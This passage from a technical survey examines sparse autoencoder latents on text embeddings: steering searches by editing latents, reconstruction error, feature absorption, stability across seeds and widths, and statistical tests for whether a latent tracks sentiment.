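$$(q+\delta d_i)\cdot x = q\cdot x+\delta\,(d_i\cdot x)$$

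The effect of switching off a latent is just as simple to calculate when a search compares sparse codes. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, the query is about the effect of kidney stones on quality of life, and four latents account for 77% of the similarity between the query and the top passage. Their figures imply that switching off the "quality of life" latent in the query would lower that passage's score by 0.30, from about 0.77 to about 0.47. The score of an irrelevant passage in sixth place would fall by 0.18, from 0.56 to 0.38, so the top passage would still rank above it.

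Steering an embedding therefore tests whether the latent's direction has the effect its label suggests, rather than uncovering a hidden mechanism. The label reflects the latent's encoder row, while the edit uses its decoder direction. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' computer science dictionaries, the two have an average cosine similarity of only 0.57. A latent could therefore be active on complaints but have a decoder direction that mainly adds the subject matter of those complaints.

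### Ways to edit an embedding

The simplest edit sets a latent's activation $z_i$ to zero and decodes the rest of the code. If $\hat x$ is the ordinary reconstruction, the result is

$$\hat x' = \hat x - z_i d_i$$

A second method skips the autoencoder and adds a multiple of the direction to the original embedding:

$$x' = x+\delta d_i$$

Adding one latent's direction to $x$ can also change other latents because their directions overlap. In the earlier example with five latents and $k=2$, adding 0.5 times direction 4 to $x$ gives (0.424, 1.232, 0.060). Encoding this new vector activates latent 4 at 0.69, but it also raises latent 1 from 1.00 to 1.24. Latent 2 falls from 0.50 to 0.29 and drops out of the top two.

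The Notion project tried to prevent this with a gradient-based edit. If $E(x)$ is the code of $x$, and $t$ is the same code with only the chosen latent changed, the method looks for

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'}\|E(x')-t\|_2^2$$

The method starts with the embedding produced by simple addition, then adjusts the whole embedding over several hundred small steps so that the other latents move back towards their original values.

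O'Neill and colleagues tested a similar method that adjusts the code instead of the embedding. Over ten steps, it brought the result closer to the target when they switched on a random inactive latent, but not when they switched off an active one. This may be because a TopK encoder fills the vacant place with another latent, so the target cannot be reached.

### What happens to the reconstruction error

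Decoding an edited code gives $\hat x+\delta d_i$ rather than $x+\delta d_i$, so the result lacks everything the dictionary failed to encode. In the five-latent example, switching off latent 2 and decoding gives (0.60, 0.80, 0.00), while subtracting that latent's contribution from the original embedding gives (0.664, 0.752, 0.060). The two results differ by the small amount of direction 3 that the autoencoder left out.

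The information lost in reconstruction can be larger than the edit. Shin and Kim's dictionary leaves about 7% of the variance unexplained, and 32 active latents account for the other 93%. If their contributions are roughly perpendicular, the average latent accounts for about 3%, less than half of the unexplained share. Reconstruction also reorders search results even when no latent is edited. For Park and colleagues' dictionaries, the rank correlation between results from the original embeddings and results from unedited reconstructions was 0.93 with 32 active latents and 0.96 with 128.

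One remedy is to add the error back after decoding, as the Notion project did in one of its methods:

$$\hat x'+(x-\hat x)=x+(z_i'-z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i'$ is the new activation. The Notion researcher hoped that passing through the autoencoder would also undo some of the interference between latents. But the formula shows that this edit moves the embedding along the same line as simple addition, so only the distance can differ. Another remedy is to compare the edited results with those of an unedited reconstruction, which isolates the effect of the edit.

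### Steered searches

O'Neill and colleagues ran a test with 50 literature queries in each of their two fields. For each query, they switched off one randomly chosen active latent and turned up an unrelated inactive one, using only latents with very high label scores. A language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the edit and tried to pick the changed latents from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same two changes.

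Edits to latents were easier to identify than rewritten queries that had moved equally far from the original. At a cosine of 0.75 with the original query, accuracy was about 20% higher for latent edits than for rewriting. The test shows that many labels describe a recognisable effect on search results. Whether the rest of the query's meaning survived is unclear, because cosine measures only how far the query moved. The researchers also made some extreme edits, setting activations as high as 5, when the strongest activation among their printed examples is 0.39.

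Kang and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, in which they turned up latents that matched queries to relevant documents. In one test, they raised each query's most active latent in the relevant documents. With the largest increase, a relevant document ranked first for every query. In another test, they raised the latent that the relevant documents activated most, this time in the query. Results improved at first, but got worse once the increase was about twice a typical activation.

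Bouchacourt and Brison object that the test is circular because it uses the relevant documents both to choose which latent to raise and to score the result. The perfect score on the document side is especially weak evidence. If the search uses dot products, raising the latent by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,(q\cdot d_i)$ to the score of every relevant document and nothing to the others. Any direction with a positive dot product with the query would therefore put the relevant documents first if $\delta$ were large enough, whatever the direction meant.

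Kang and colleagues' case studies are closer to how someone would use steering. They took five questions that could each be answered from two perspectives and turned up one latent for each perspective, ten in all. For a question about the main purpose of a university education, turning up a latent for jobs and wages raised the number of matching passages in the top five from two to three. A latent for learning and growth raised it from three to five. Across all ten edits, the number of matching passages rose from 16 to 39 out of a possible 50. One latent, for healing and vitality, had no effect.

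A passage can match a latent's concept without being a good answer to the question. For a question about what shapes people's decisions when buying glasses, turning up a latent for eye health retrieved a passage asking what time of day to have an eye exam. Kang and colleagues warn that changing a latent may not always have the desired effect.

Shin and Kim report four individual cases. The first query was about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators. When they switched off the latent labelled "Industrial Safety", the top result, about safety during maintenance work, fell to ninth place, and sentences about rest breaks for drivers and permits for filming moved up. In the other three cases, they switched off latents for jumping, bridges and climate change, and the results shifted towards sports records, construction delays and general policy.

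These examples fit the labels, but Shin and Kim decode the edited query without adding the reconstruction error back and report no results for an unedited reconstruction. Their similarity scores suggest this matters. In the jumping case, a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell should have become less similar to the query, but its score rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495. The top scores also rose in the other two cases with printed scores. Perhaps decoding moved the queries closer to the average embedding, which would raise their similarity to most sentences. The ranking could still reflect the missing latent, but the printed results aren't enough to separate the two effects.

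### Edited sentences

The Notion project could also see the effect of an edit in text, because its embedding model came with a decoder that turns vectors back into text. The researcher edited the embedding of a short passage about software that helps people think and create, then decoded the result. Editing a latent for baking produced a passage about ice cream and smoothies, and editing one for French text produced broken French.

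In the same passage, adding the direction for nautical terms changed most of the wording, while the gradient-based edit kept more of it, changing "more prolific dreamers" to "more prolific swimmers". After hundreds of edits, the researcher's impression was that addition worked best for broad properties such as topic and voice, and the gradient method for narrow ones such as a particular word or number. A broad change of tone may need several related latents to change together, which the gradient method is designed to prevent.

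The researcher chose these examples by hand and made no systematic comparison. The decoder also adds uncertainty, since it may invent details when turning an unusual vector into fluent text. The broken French, for instance, mentions game theory, which is not in the original passage.

### Removing language from embeddings

In the most thorough retrieval experiment, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (*LANGSAE EDITING*, 2026) edited many latents at once to try to stop multilingual searches from favouring documents in the language of the query. They trained a dictionary of 262,144 latents on embeddings from a multilingual version of E5. The dictionary allows up to 4,096 active latents per text, four times the number of coordinates in the embedding, and leaves only 0.2% of the variance unexplained.

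For each language, they switched off the latents active on at least 99.9% of its texts. They also switched off every latent that passed this threshold in two or more languages. They applied the edit to queries and documents, then tested it on collections where every passage exists in several languages. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first 20 results. The table also includes a second embedding model, from Jina, with its own dictionary.

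| Embeddings used | E5, Belebele | E5, XQuAD | Jina, Belebele | Jina, XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 | 0.540 | 0.741 |
| Reconstructed, no edit | 0.541 | 0.720 | 0.541 | 0.753 |
| Edited | 0.653 | 0.861 | 0.543 | 0.756 |

For E5, the gain came from the edit, since reconstruction alone made little difference. For Chinese queries on Belebele, the average number of irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 fell from 17.0 to 5.3, while the number of relevant passages in any language rose from 2.6 to 6.8. For Jina, the edit added almost nothing, and most of the small gain on XQuAD came from reconstruction.

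It is less clear that the edit removes only language identity. When Kim and colleagues switched off only the latents specific to one language, the Belebele score for E5 fell to 0.518, below the original score. Most of the benefit therefore depended on latents common to several languages. They suggest these latents may reflect shared scripts or ways of splitting words into tokens. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.5% switched off many more latents and reduced the score to 0.087.

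Subtracting each language's average embedding might work just as well, and it requires no dictionary. A latent that is active on nearly every text in a language adds a nearly constant vector if its strength varies little, so removing such latents would be much like subtracting that average. The researchers compared their method with removing the same dominant directions from all embeddings, which scored 0.539, but that baseline doesn't treat each language separately.

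### What a sentiment test would need

To test a complaint latent, a researcher could search for reviews of one hotel and then turn the latent up in the query. Complaints about the hotel should move above praise for it, while reviews of other hotels stay below both. Turning up a praise latent should have the opposite effect. The outcome depends on how far the researcher turns the latent up, as this invented example shows:

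| Review | Dot product with the latent's direction | Original score | Score at $\delta=0.4$ | Score at $\delta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the hotel | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Complaint about the hotel | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Complaint about another hotel | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The complaint about the hotel ranks above the praise once $\delta$ exceeds 0.2. Above 0.67, the complaint about another hotel ranks first, so the top result is no longer about the right hotel. A convincing test would report both polarity and subject for many hotels over a range of $\delta$ values. Where possible, it would also keep the aspect fixed, for example by comparing praise and complaints about the same breakfast. Otherwise, a latent for bad service could pass the test by moving reviews about staff up the ranking.

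None of the embedding studies described here ran such a test. The nearest result comes from *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces* (2026), where an analyst picks out a few positive and negative reviews and a language model describes what each group has in common. The system uses these descriptions to rearrange a map of the reviews, which brings reviews with similar sentiment closer together even when they concern different kinds of product. However, the method adds text instead of changing a latent, and it doesn't hold the product fixed.

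Work on generated text offers a closer model for the measurements. Radford and colleagues made their network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the value of its sentiment unit. *Disentangled Representations for Manipulation of Sentiment in Text* (2017) reports changing the sentiment of sentences by moving their representations, while largely preserving the rest of their meaning. In *SAE-SSV* (2025), which steers language models, a judge accepts an output only if it is clearly positive, stays on the original subject and isn't repetitive. A search experiment could apply the first two criteria to its results.

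### Side effects, redundancy and missing baselines

Even a successful reordering could have side effects. O'Neill and colleagues found that strong edits often activated correlated latents and could move an embedding far from those the dictionary was trained on. Smaller edits and the gradient method can reduce both effects. For sentiment, some of the extra activations may be useful, since a more negative query should probably activate latents for several kinds of complaint. A change of hotel or subject would not be useful, so it has to be measured separately.

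Switching a latent off is harder to interpret when other latents also encode polarity, because removing one may barely change the results. Deleting Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit, for example, barely reduced accuracy. A null result therefore doesn't show that the latent fails to track sentiment. Turning the latent up is a better test of what its direction does, and switching off related latents together can show how much they contribute as a group. O'Neill and colleagues did this with feature families and got about the same accuracy as with single latents, although only switching families off beat query rewriting. However, an effect that requires a whole family doesn't show that any one latent in it tracks the concept.

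The studies also lack important comparisons with a random direction and a probe direction. A random direction of the same length would show how much reordering any edit of that size causes. But it would be an easy baseline to beat, since in 1,024 dimensions it would be almost perpendicular to most embeddings. The directions of randomly chosen latents would be a stricter control because embeddings vary along them. O'Neill and colleagues' five-option test partly makes up for the missing random control, since an arbitrary edit would not make the language model much more likely to choose the right label.

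The comparison with a probe matters more for sentiment, because labelled reviews are easy to get. A researcher could steer with the difference between the average negative and average positive embedding, preferably using reviews of the same hotels so that differences in subject cancel out. This is often a better direction to add than a probe's weights, which are chosen to detect a property. Guo and colleagues point out that the way embeddings vary with a probe's score can differ from the direction of the probe's weights.

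As with detection, one argument for latents is that they are more useful for discovery, because they can suggest edits nobody had thought of. But for polarity, someone still has to find the right latent and check its effect, which requires at least some labelled reviews. If the difference between averages reorders the reviews equally well with fewer changes of subject, the latent would have no practical advantage for steering, though it may still track sentiment.

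## Would another dictionary contain the same latent?

A label or a steering test describes one latent in one dictionary. A second dictionary trained on the same embeddings may not contain that latent, because latents depend on the dictionary's width, the number of active latents, the training texts and the random seed, as well as on the embedding model. Common latents tend to reappear, while rare ones often don't. Most of the evidence comes from dictionaries for the internal activations of language models. The one large study of text embeddings, from 2026, found more agreement between dictionaries than the earlier work suggests.

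### How a "negative review" latent loses complaints about service

A narrow dictionary trained on hotel reviews might have room for only one latent for dissatisfaction, which an analyst could label "negative review". A wider dictionary might instead have separate latents for bad service, dirty rooms and poor food. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Splitting does little harm by itself, because an analyst who finds all the specific latents can add them together.

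Absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary keeps its general latent, but that latent stops activating on texts that a more specific latent covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and proved that it can lower an autoencoder's loss.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 reviews, of which 300 are negative, and 100 of those complain about service. Being negative adds a direction $n$ to a review's embedding, and complaining about service adds a direction $s$. Both directions have length one, and they are at right angles. The dictionary can encode these reviews with separate latents, one with direction $n$ and the other with direction $s$. It can also encode them with absorption, where the second latent has direction $(n+s)/\sqrt2$ and so adds the complaint and the negativity together.

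| Reviews | Separate latents: "negative", "service" | With absorption: "negative", "service" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 negative for other reasons | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 100 complaining about service | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| 700 favourable | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sum of all activations | 400 | 341 |
| Number of non-zero activations | 400 | 300 |

Both codes rebuild every review perfectly, but absorption reduces the L1 penalty by 15%. The encoder can produce the second code. If the general latent's encoder row is $n-s$, its dot product is 1 for a review with only $n$ and $1-1=0$ for a review with both $n$ and $s$.

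Absorption can also be partial. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (none) to 1 (full), let $p_{11}$ be the share of reviews that are negative and complain about service, and let $p_{10}$ be the share that are negative for other reasons. The average sum of the two activations is

$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)+p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so more absorption always lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues' own formula is $p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$, which gives a larger reduction because their proof lets the length of the specific latent's direction exceed one. Autoencoders that fix the length still get a reduction, but a smaller one.

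TopK has no sparsity penalty, but it also encourages absorption, because absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent that improves the reconstruction.

The "negative review" latent now misses a third of the negative reviews, yet its label looks good. All its top texts are negative, and only 100 of the 800 reviews that don't activate it are negative, so its normalized aggregate score would be 0.875. The errors are also systematic, so a hotel whose guests complain only about service would have an average activation of zero and appear to have no unhappy guests.

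### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues first reproduced the effect with four artificial properties and four latents. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific property occurred only together with a more general one, the latent for the general property switched off whenever the specific property was present.

A guest can mention a curt receptionist in a favourable review, so a specific complaint doesn't always come with negative sentiment overall. In a version where the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. In another version, the general property varied in strength. Its latent fell to 0.22 when both properties were at full strength, and to zero when the general one was at 0.75. A sentiment latent with partial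 absorption could therefore activate only weakly on a complaint about service, however angry the guest was.

For real models, the researchers chose a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They used public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In one of these, a latent seemed to track words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had little effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

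Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including some TopK ones, and there was more of it in dictionaries that were wider or had fewer active latents. No single latent matched a linear probe. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed part. The experiments don't cover sentiment or text embeddings.

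### Different random seeds

Training starts from random weights set by the random seed. The loss has many local minima, so different seeds can lead to different dictionaries that are about equally good.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They paired the latents one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this definition, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

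Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap fell with more latents or a higher $k$, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. This matters here because most dictionaries for text embeddings use TopK.

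Shared latents had better label scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, with a score of 0.865, tracked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest match in the other dictionary was largely unrelated. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. Stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. Unstable latents each contributed little, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But as a group, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. For example, two dictionaries might use the same plane for kinds of disappointment but divide it differently. One could have latents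 for angry and resigned reviews, and the other for broken promises and poor value. These latents would not match across the dictionaries, although both pairs would describe the same variation.

### Wider dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether widening a dictionary until nothing new appeared would produce a unique and complete list of latents that can't be divided further. They mainly used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

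Inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one tested whether the smaller one was complete. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary lacked information they carried. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information, which was then added twice. A cosine similarity of 0.7 with the nearest existing latent roughly separated the two groups. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size.

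To test whether latents can be divided, "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four parts and explained 55% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that read only the labels of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

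Sparsity explains why such combinations form. A dictionary could describe opinions about five aspects of a hotel with seven latents, two for polarity and five for the aspects, and each opinion would activate two of them. With ten latents, one for each combination of polarity and aspect, each opinion activates only one. A wider dictionary has room for the ten, but if it uses them, it no longer has a separate latent for polarity.

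Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied the opposite case, in which several latents share one concept. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, they measured the overlap between two latents as the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Removing the links between latents with little overlap left separate clusters. One cluster was active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One of its latents was active in every case, and others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent was stronger than the "all of" latent for "many of" and weaker for "almost all of".

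Degrees of satisfaction could work the same way, with "rather disappointing" encoded as a balance between two latents. Either latent alone would capture only part of the scale. Clusters became smaller and less common as the dictionaries widened, so width makes latents more independent of each other. In Leask and colleagues' results, it also makes them more specific.

### Partly random dictionaries and random models

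If good scores showed that a dictionary had found the model's own directions, a dictionary with random directions should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, they let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random starting point, keeping the cosine between the two at 0.8 or above. In others, they froze the decoder directions or the encoder rows.

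These partly random dictionaries scored close to normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying texts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. This helps explain why seeds matter so much. If a dictionary can score well while its directions stay near their random starting points, a different start can easily give different latents that score equally well.

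Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder mostly found the most common ones. Three types recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions although they explained 71% of the variance, so high explained variance is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right latents. TopK, the usual choice for text embeddings, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally common.

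Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model's weights instead of the dictionary. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained TopK dictionaries on the activations, had a language model label 100 latents from each, and scored the labels with fuzzing. In many settings, scores were about as high as for trained models, especially with larger models. As a control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance.

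A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, and this seems to be enough to produce latents that track particular words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in randomised models. They stress that dictionaries for trained models may still capture much more than those for random ones, even though average label scores don't show it.

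The same control would be useful for text embeddings because, with mean pooling, even a randomised model would probably give similar vectors to reviews that use similar words. A latent labelled "disappointment" could then come from vocabulary alone. To show that the latent depends on what the embedding model has learned, a researcher would have to show that it predicts sentiment better than the best latent from the randomised model.

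### Matryoshka dictionaries and other remedies

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in order and requires the first few to rebuild the vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If $\hat x_{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction loss is

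$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\|x-\hat x_{(m)}\|_2^2$$

where the sum runs over the chosen group sizes. Gemini Embedding 2 applies the same idea to the coordinates of the embedding, whereas here it applies to the latents.

In the review example, suppose the first group contains only the "negative review" latent. On a complaint about service, that group's squared error is 1 if the latent is active and 2 if it is off. Absorption would therefore add 100 to the squared error over the 100 complaints and reduce the penalty by only $59\lambda$, so it would lower the total loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.7. This protection depends on the general latent being in an early group, and the polarity latent might not be in one if subject matter changes the embeddings much more than tone does.

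*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the method on artificial data similar to Chanin and colleagues'. In the standard autoencoder, the general latent was inactive whenever a specific one was active, and the Matryoshka version avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises benchmark results on Gemma 2 2B, where Matryoshka dictionaries had competitive reconstruction and substantially less absorption and splitting than other types. They were also among the best for classifying texts with a few latents. But the method doesn't ensure that the same latents appear in another run or at another sparsity, and the extra reconstructions add computation to training.

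Matryoshka dictionaries were also one of the three types that recovered only 7 to 9% of the known directions in Korznikov and colleagues' test. These directions occurred independently, and none represented a more specific case of another, so the test didn't include absorption, the problem that Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to solve. The result still suggests that solving absorption won't by itself make a dictionary correct.

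Gerasimov and colleagues address differences between seeds more directly, by building a new dictionary from the distinct latents of several runs. The new dictionary was more stable and explained as much variance as before, but the method requires several training runs instead of one.

Another proposal deals with dead latents, which Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, call feature starvation. They argue that latents die because of the geometry of the problem, and not only because the data lack variety. When many directions overlap heavily, a small change in the input can change which latents belong in the best sparse code, and a one-layer encoder can't learn such an erratic rule. Their loss adds two things to the standard one:

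$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i|z_i|+\lambda_2\|z\|_2^2$$

The weight $w_i$ is small for latents that have recently been very active, which reduces their shrinkage, and large for the others. The squared term makes the best code change more smoothly with the input.

| Language model, about 32 active latents | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, new method | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new method |
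|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |

The method keeps more latents alive, but on the larger model it loses more than half of the explained variance. With 16 active latents on Pythia, it had more dead latents than TopK (6.6% against 2.3%). The comparison also leaves out the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used to keep TopK latents alive. The study shows that overlap between directions contributes to dead latents and that a smoother loss can reduce them. It doesn't compare latents between runs, so it can't show that a dictionary with fewer dead latents is more reproducible. Dead latents have also been rare in dictionaries for text embeddings.

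### Are text embeddings more stable?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the strongest case for stable latents, and they tested it on text embeddings. Their theory assumes that every embedding is a sparse sum of fixed directions, which they call atoms. Under further assumptions, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms will still contain the most common ones. More precisely, it contains atom $i$ if

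$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of texts in which the atom is active, $m$ is the dictionary's width, the sum covers all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary widens, the sum shrinks and more atoms qualify.

The researchers trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, using Gemini Embedding 2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Matching by activations instead gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

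These figures are much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30 to 42%, but the two tests differ. A direction from a small dictionary has many more possible matches in a larger one, and Paulo and Belrose counted a match only when both the encoder and decoder agreed. Small dictionaries also contain mostly common latents, which are the most likely to have a match. In both studies, the rarest latents were the least likely to have one, so the results are more compatible than they look.

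A second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of texts. They shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, gave directions that overlapped by at most 15% across collections, and usually by about 1%. So much of each dictionary depends on the training texts, but a sizeable part doesn't.

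Different embedding models don't share a vector space, so the researchers compared latents by correlating their activations instead of their directions. Most latents in the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries had no close counterpart in the other model. Of about 131,000 latents in each dictionary, about 11,000 (8%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include latents for trade tariffs and for comments in source code.

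The result most relevant to sentiment is about general latents that disappear and reappear. The researchers looked for a latent that tracks words beginning with "a" and measured the share of words it detected for four two-letter beginnings.

| Latents in the Gemini dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

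They explain this with a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has one latent for the family, it learns a mixture that is active on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no single latent covers all pets. With three, it can have one latent for each atom. By the same reasoning, a "negative review" latent could appear in a small dictionary, be missing from a medium one and appear again in a large one.

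The largest dictionaries also allowed 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 for the small ones. When the researchers allowed the small dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. Having too few active latents may therefore contribute more to splitting than width does, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption increases with sparsity. Many of the dictionaries for text embeddings, including the one for Yelp, have between 1,000 and 12,000 latents with 32 active. If sentiment behaves like first letters, a general latent is most likely to be missing in this range.

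The theory accounts for only part of what the experiments show. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the proof guarantees a number of atoms proportional to the square root of the width. For 4,096 latents that is 64 times some constant, far fewer than the roughly 2,900 that persisted. The version for general and specific atoms also assumes that exactly one specific atom in a family is active at a time, but a guest can complain about both the room and the staff in one review. Even when that version applies, it guarantees only which inputs activate a latent. The latent's direction can still differ between dictionaries, which matters for steering. The tests covered first letters, places and species, but not sentiment.

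### When an unstable latent is still useful

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the space rather than a list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the dictionary width that suits the task. Two dictionaries could contain different latents and both be accurate and helpful.

This defence is fairly strong when the goal is to describe a collection of reviews. If a latent suggests a pattern, an analyst can check the reviews for it, and the result doesn't depend on whether another seed would have produced the same latent. A saved dictionary also gives the same activations every time, so other people can repeat a measurement even if they couldn't rediscover the latent by training again.

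Instability limits what an analyst can infer from a latent's absence, because another run or a larger $k$ might produce it. The number of latents for a subject is also a poor guide to how much guests care about it, because that number changes with dictionary width. Training many dictionaries and keeping the latent that best fits the ratings makes a chance correlation more likely, because there are more candidates.

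The defence is weakest for claims about the embedding model. The presence or absence of a "negative review" latent in one dictionary doesn't show whether the model represents polarity as a single unit. A latent that reappears in dictionaries with different seeds, widths and training texts would be better evidence, although a latent that tracks a pattern in the vocabulary could reappear just as reliably.

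## Which tests would show that a latent tracks sentiment?

A latent could reappear in every dictionary and still respond to exclamation marks or the word "broken" rather than sentiment. To test whether it tracks negative sentiment, a researcher has to check at least four claims that could prove false: the latent is more active on negative reviews than on positive ones, it separates them across different products and writing styles, its activation doesn't depend on a review's subject or length, and it responds to a review's meaning rather than to particular words. A correlation with star ratings supports only the first claim, and only weakly if the researcher found the latent by searching thousands of candidates.

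### Choosing one latent from thousands

In a dictionary of 12,288 latents, the size Shin and Kim used, about 12 latents unrelated to sentiment would pass a significance threshold of 0.001 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000004 per latent and keeps the probability of any false discovery at or below 5%.

Such a strict threshold can miss real but weak associations, while an uncorrected one selects mostly unrelated latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with about 10,000 latents, of which 100 are related to the outcome. At a threshold of 0.05, a test that finds all 100 also selects about 495 unrelated latents, so 83% of the discoveries are false.

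A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of false discoveries among the selected latents. Guo and colleagues choose latents with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It selects the latents with the $r$ smallest p-values, where $r$ is the largest rank whose p-value is at most $qr/m$ and $q$ is the tolerated false discovery rate. If it selects 100 of 12,288 latents at $q=0.1$, the threshold is about 0.0008, roughly 200 times higher than Bonferroni's.

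The usual guarantee for this method assumes that the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways. Carlson argues that latents don't fit these assumptions. If ten latents all respond to phone chargers, and the sample happens to contain unusually many bad chargers, all ten would look like sentiment latents. The share of discoveries that are false could still be acceptable on average over many samples, but most discoveries in this sample would be false. Carlson's method estimates the dependence by resampling and can limit the probability that the false share exceeds a chosen level.

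A simpler safeguard is to pick the latent on one set of reviews and test it on another, so that only one latent has to be tested. This also corrects the estimate of the effect's size. If 12,288 latents were independent of one another and unrelated to the ratings, the largest correlation with the ratings of 1,000 reviews would typically be about 0.13 in absolute value, but the same latent's correlation on new reviews would be close to zero. Guo and colleagues use held-out data this way, choosing latents on 7,063 prompts and measuring their effects on another 1,755.

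None of these methods shows that an association is strong. With 10,000 reviews, a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.0000006 and passes the Bonferroni threshold, but explains only 0.25% of the variance in ratings.

### The knockoff study

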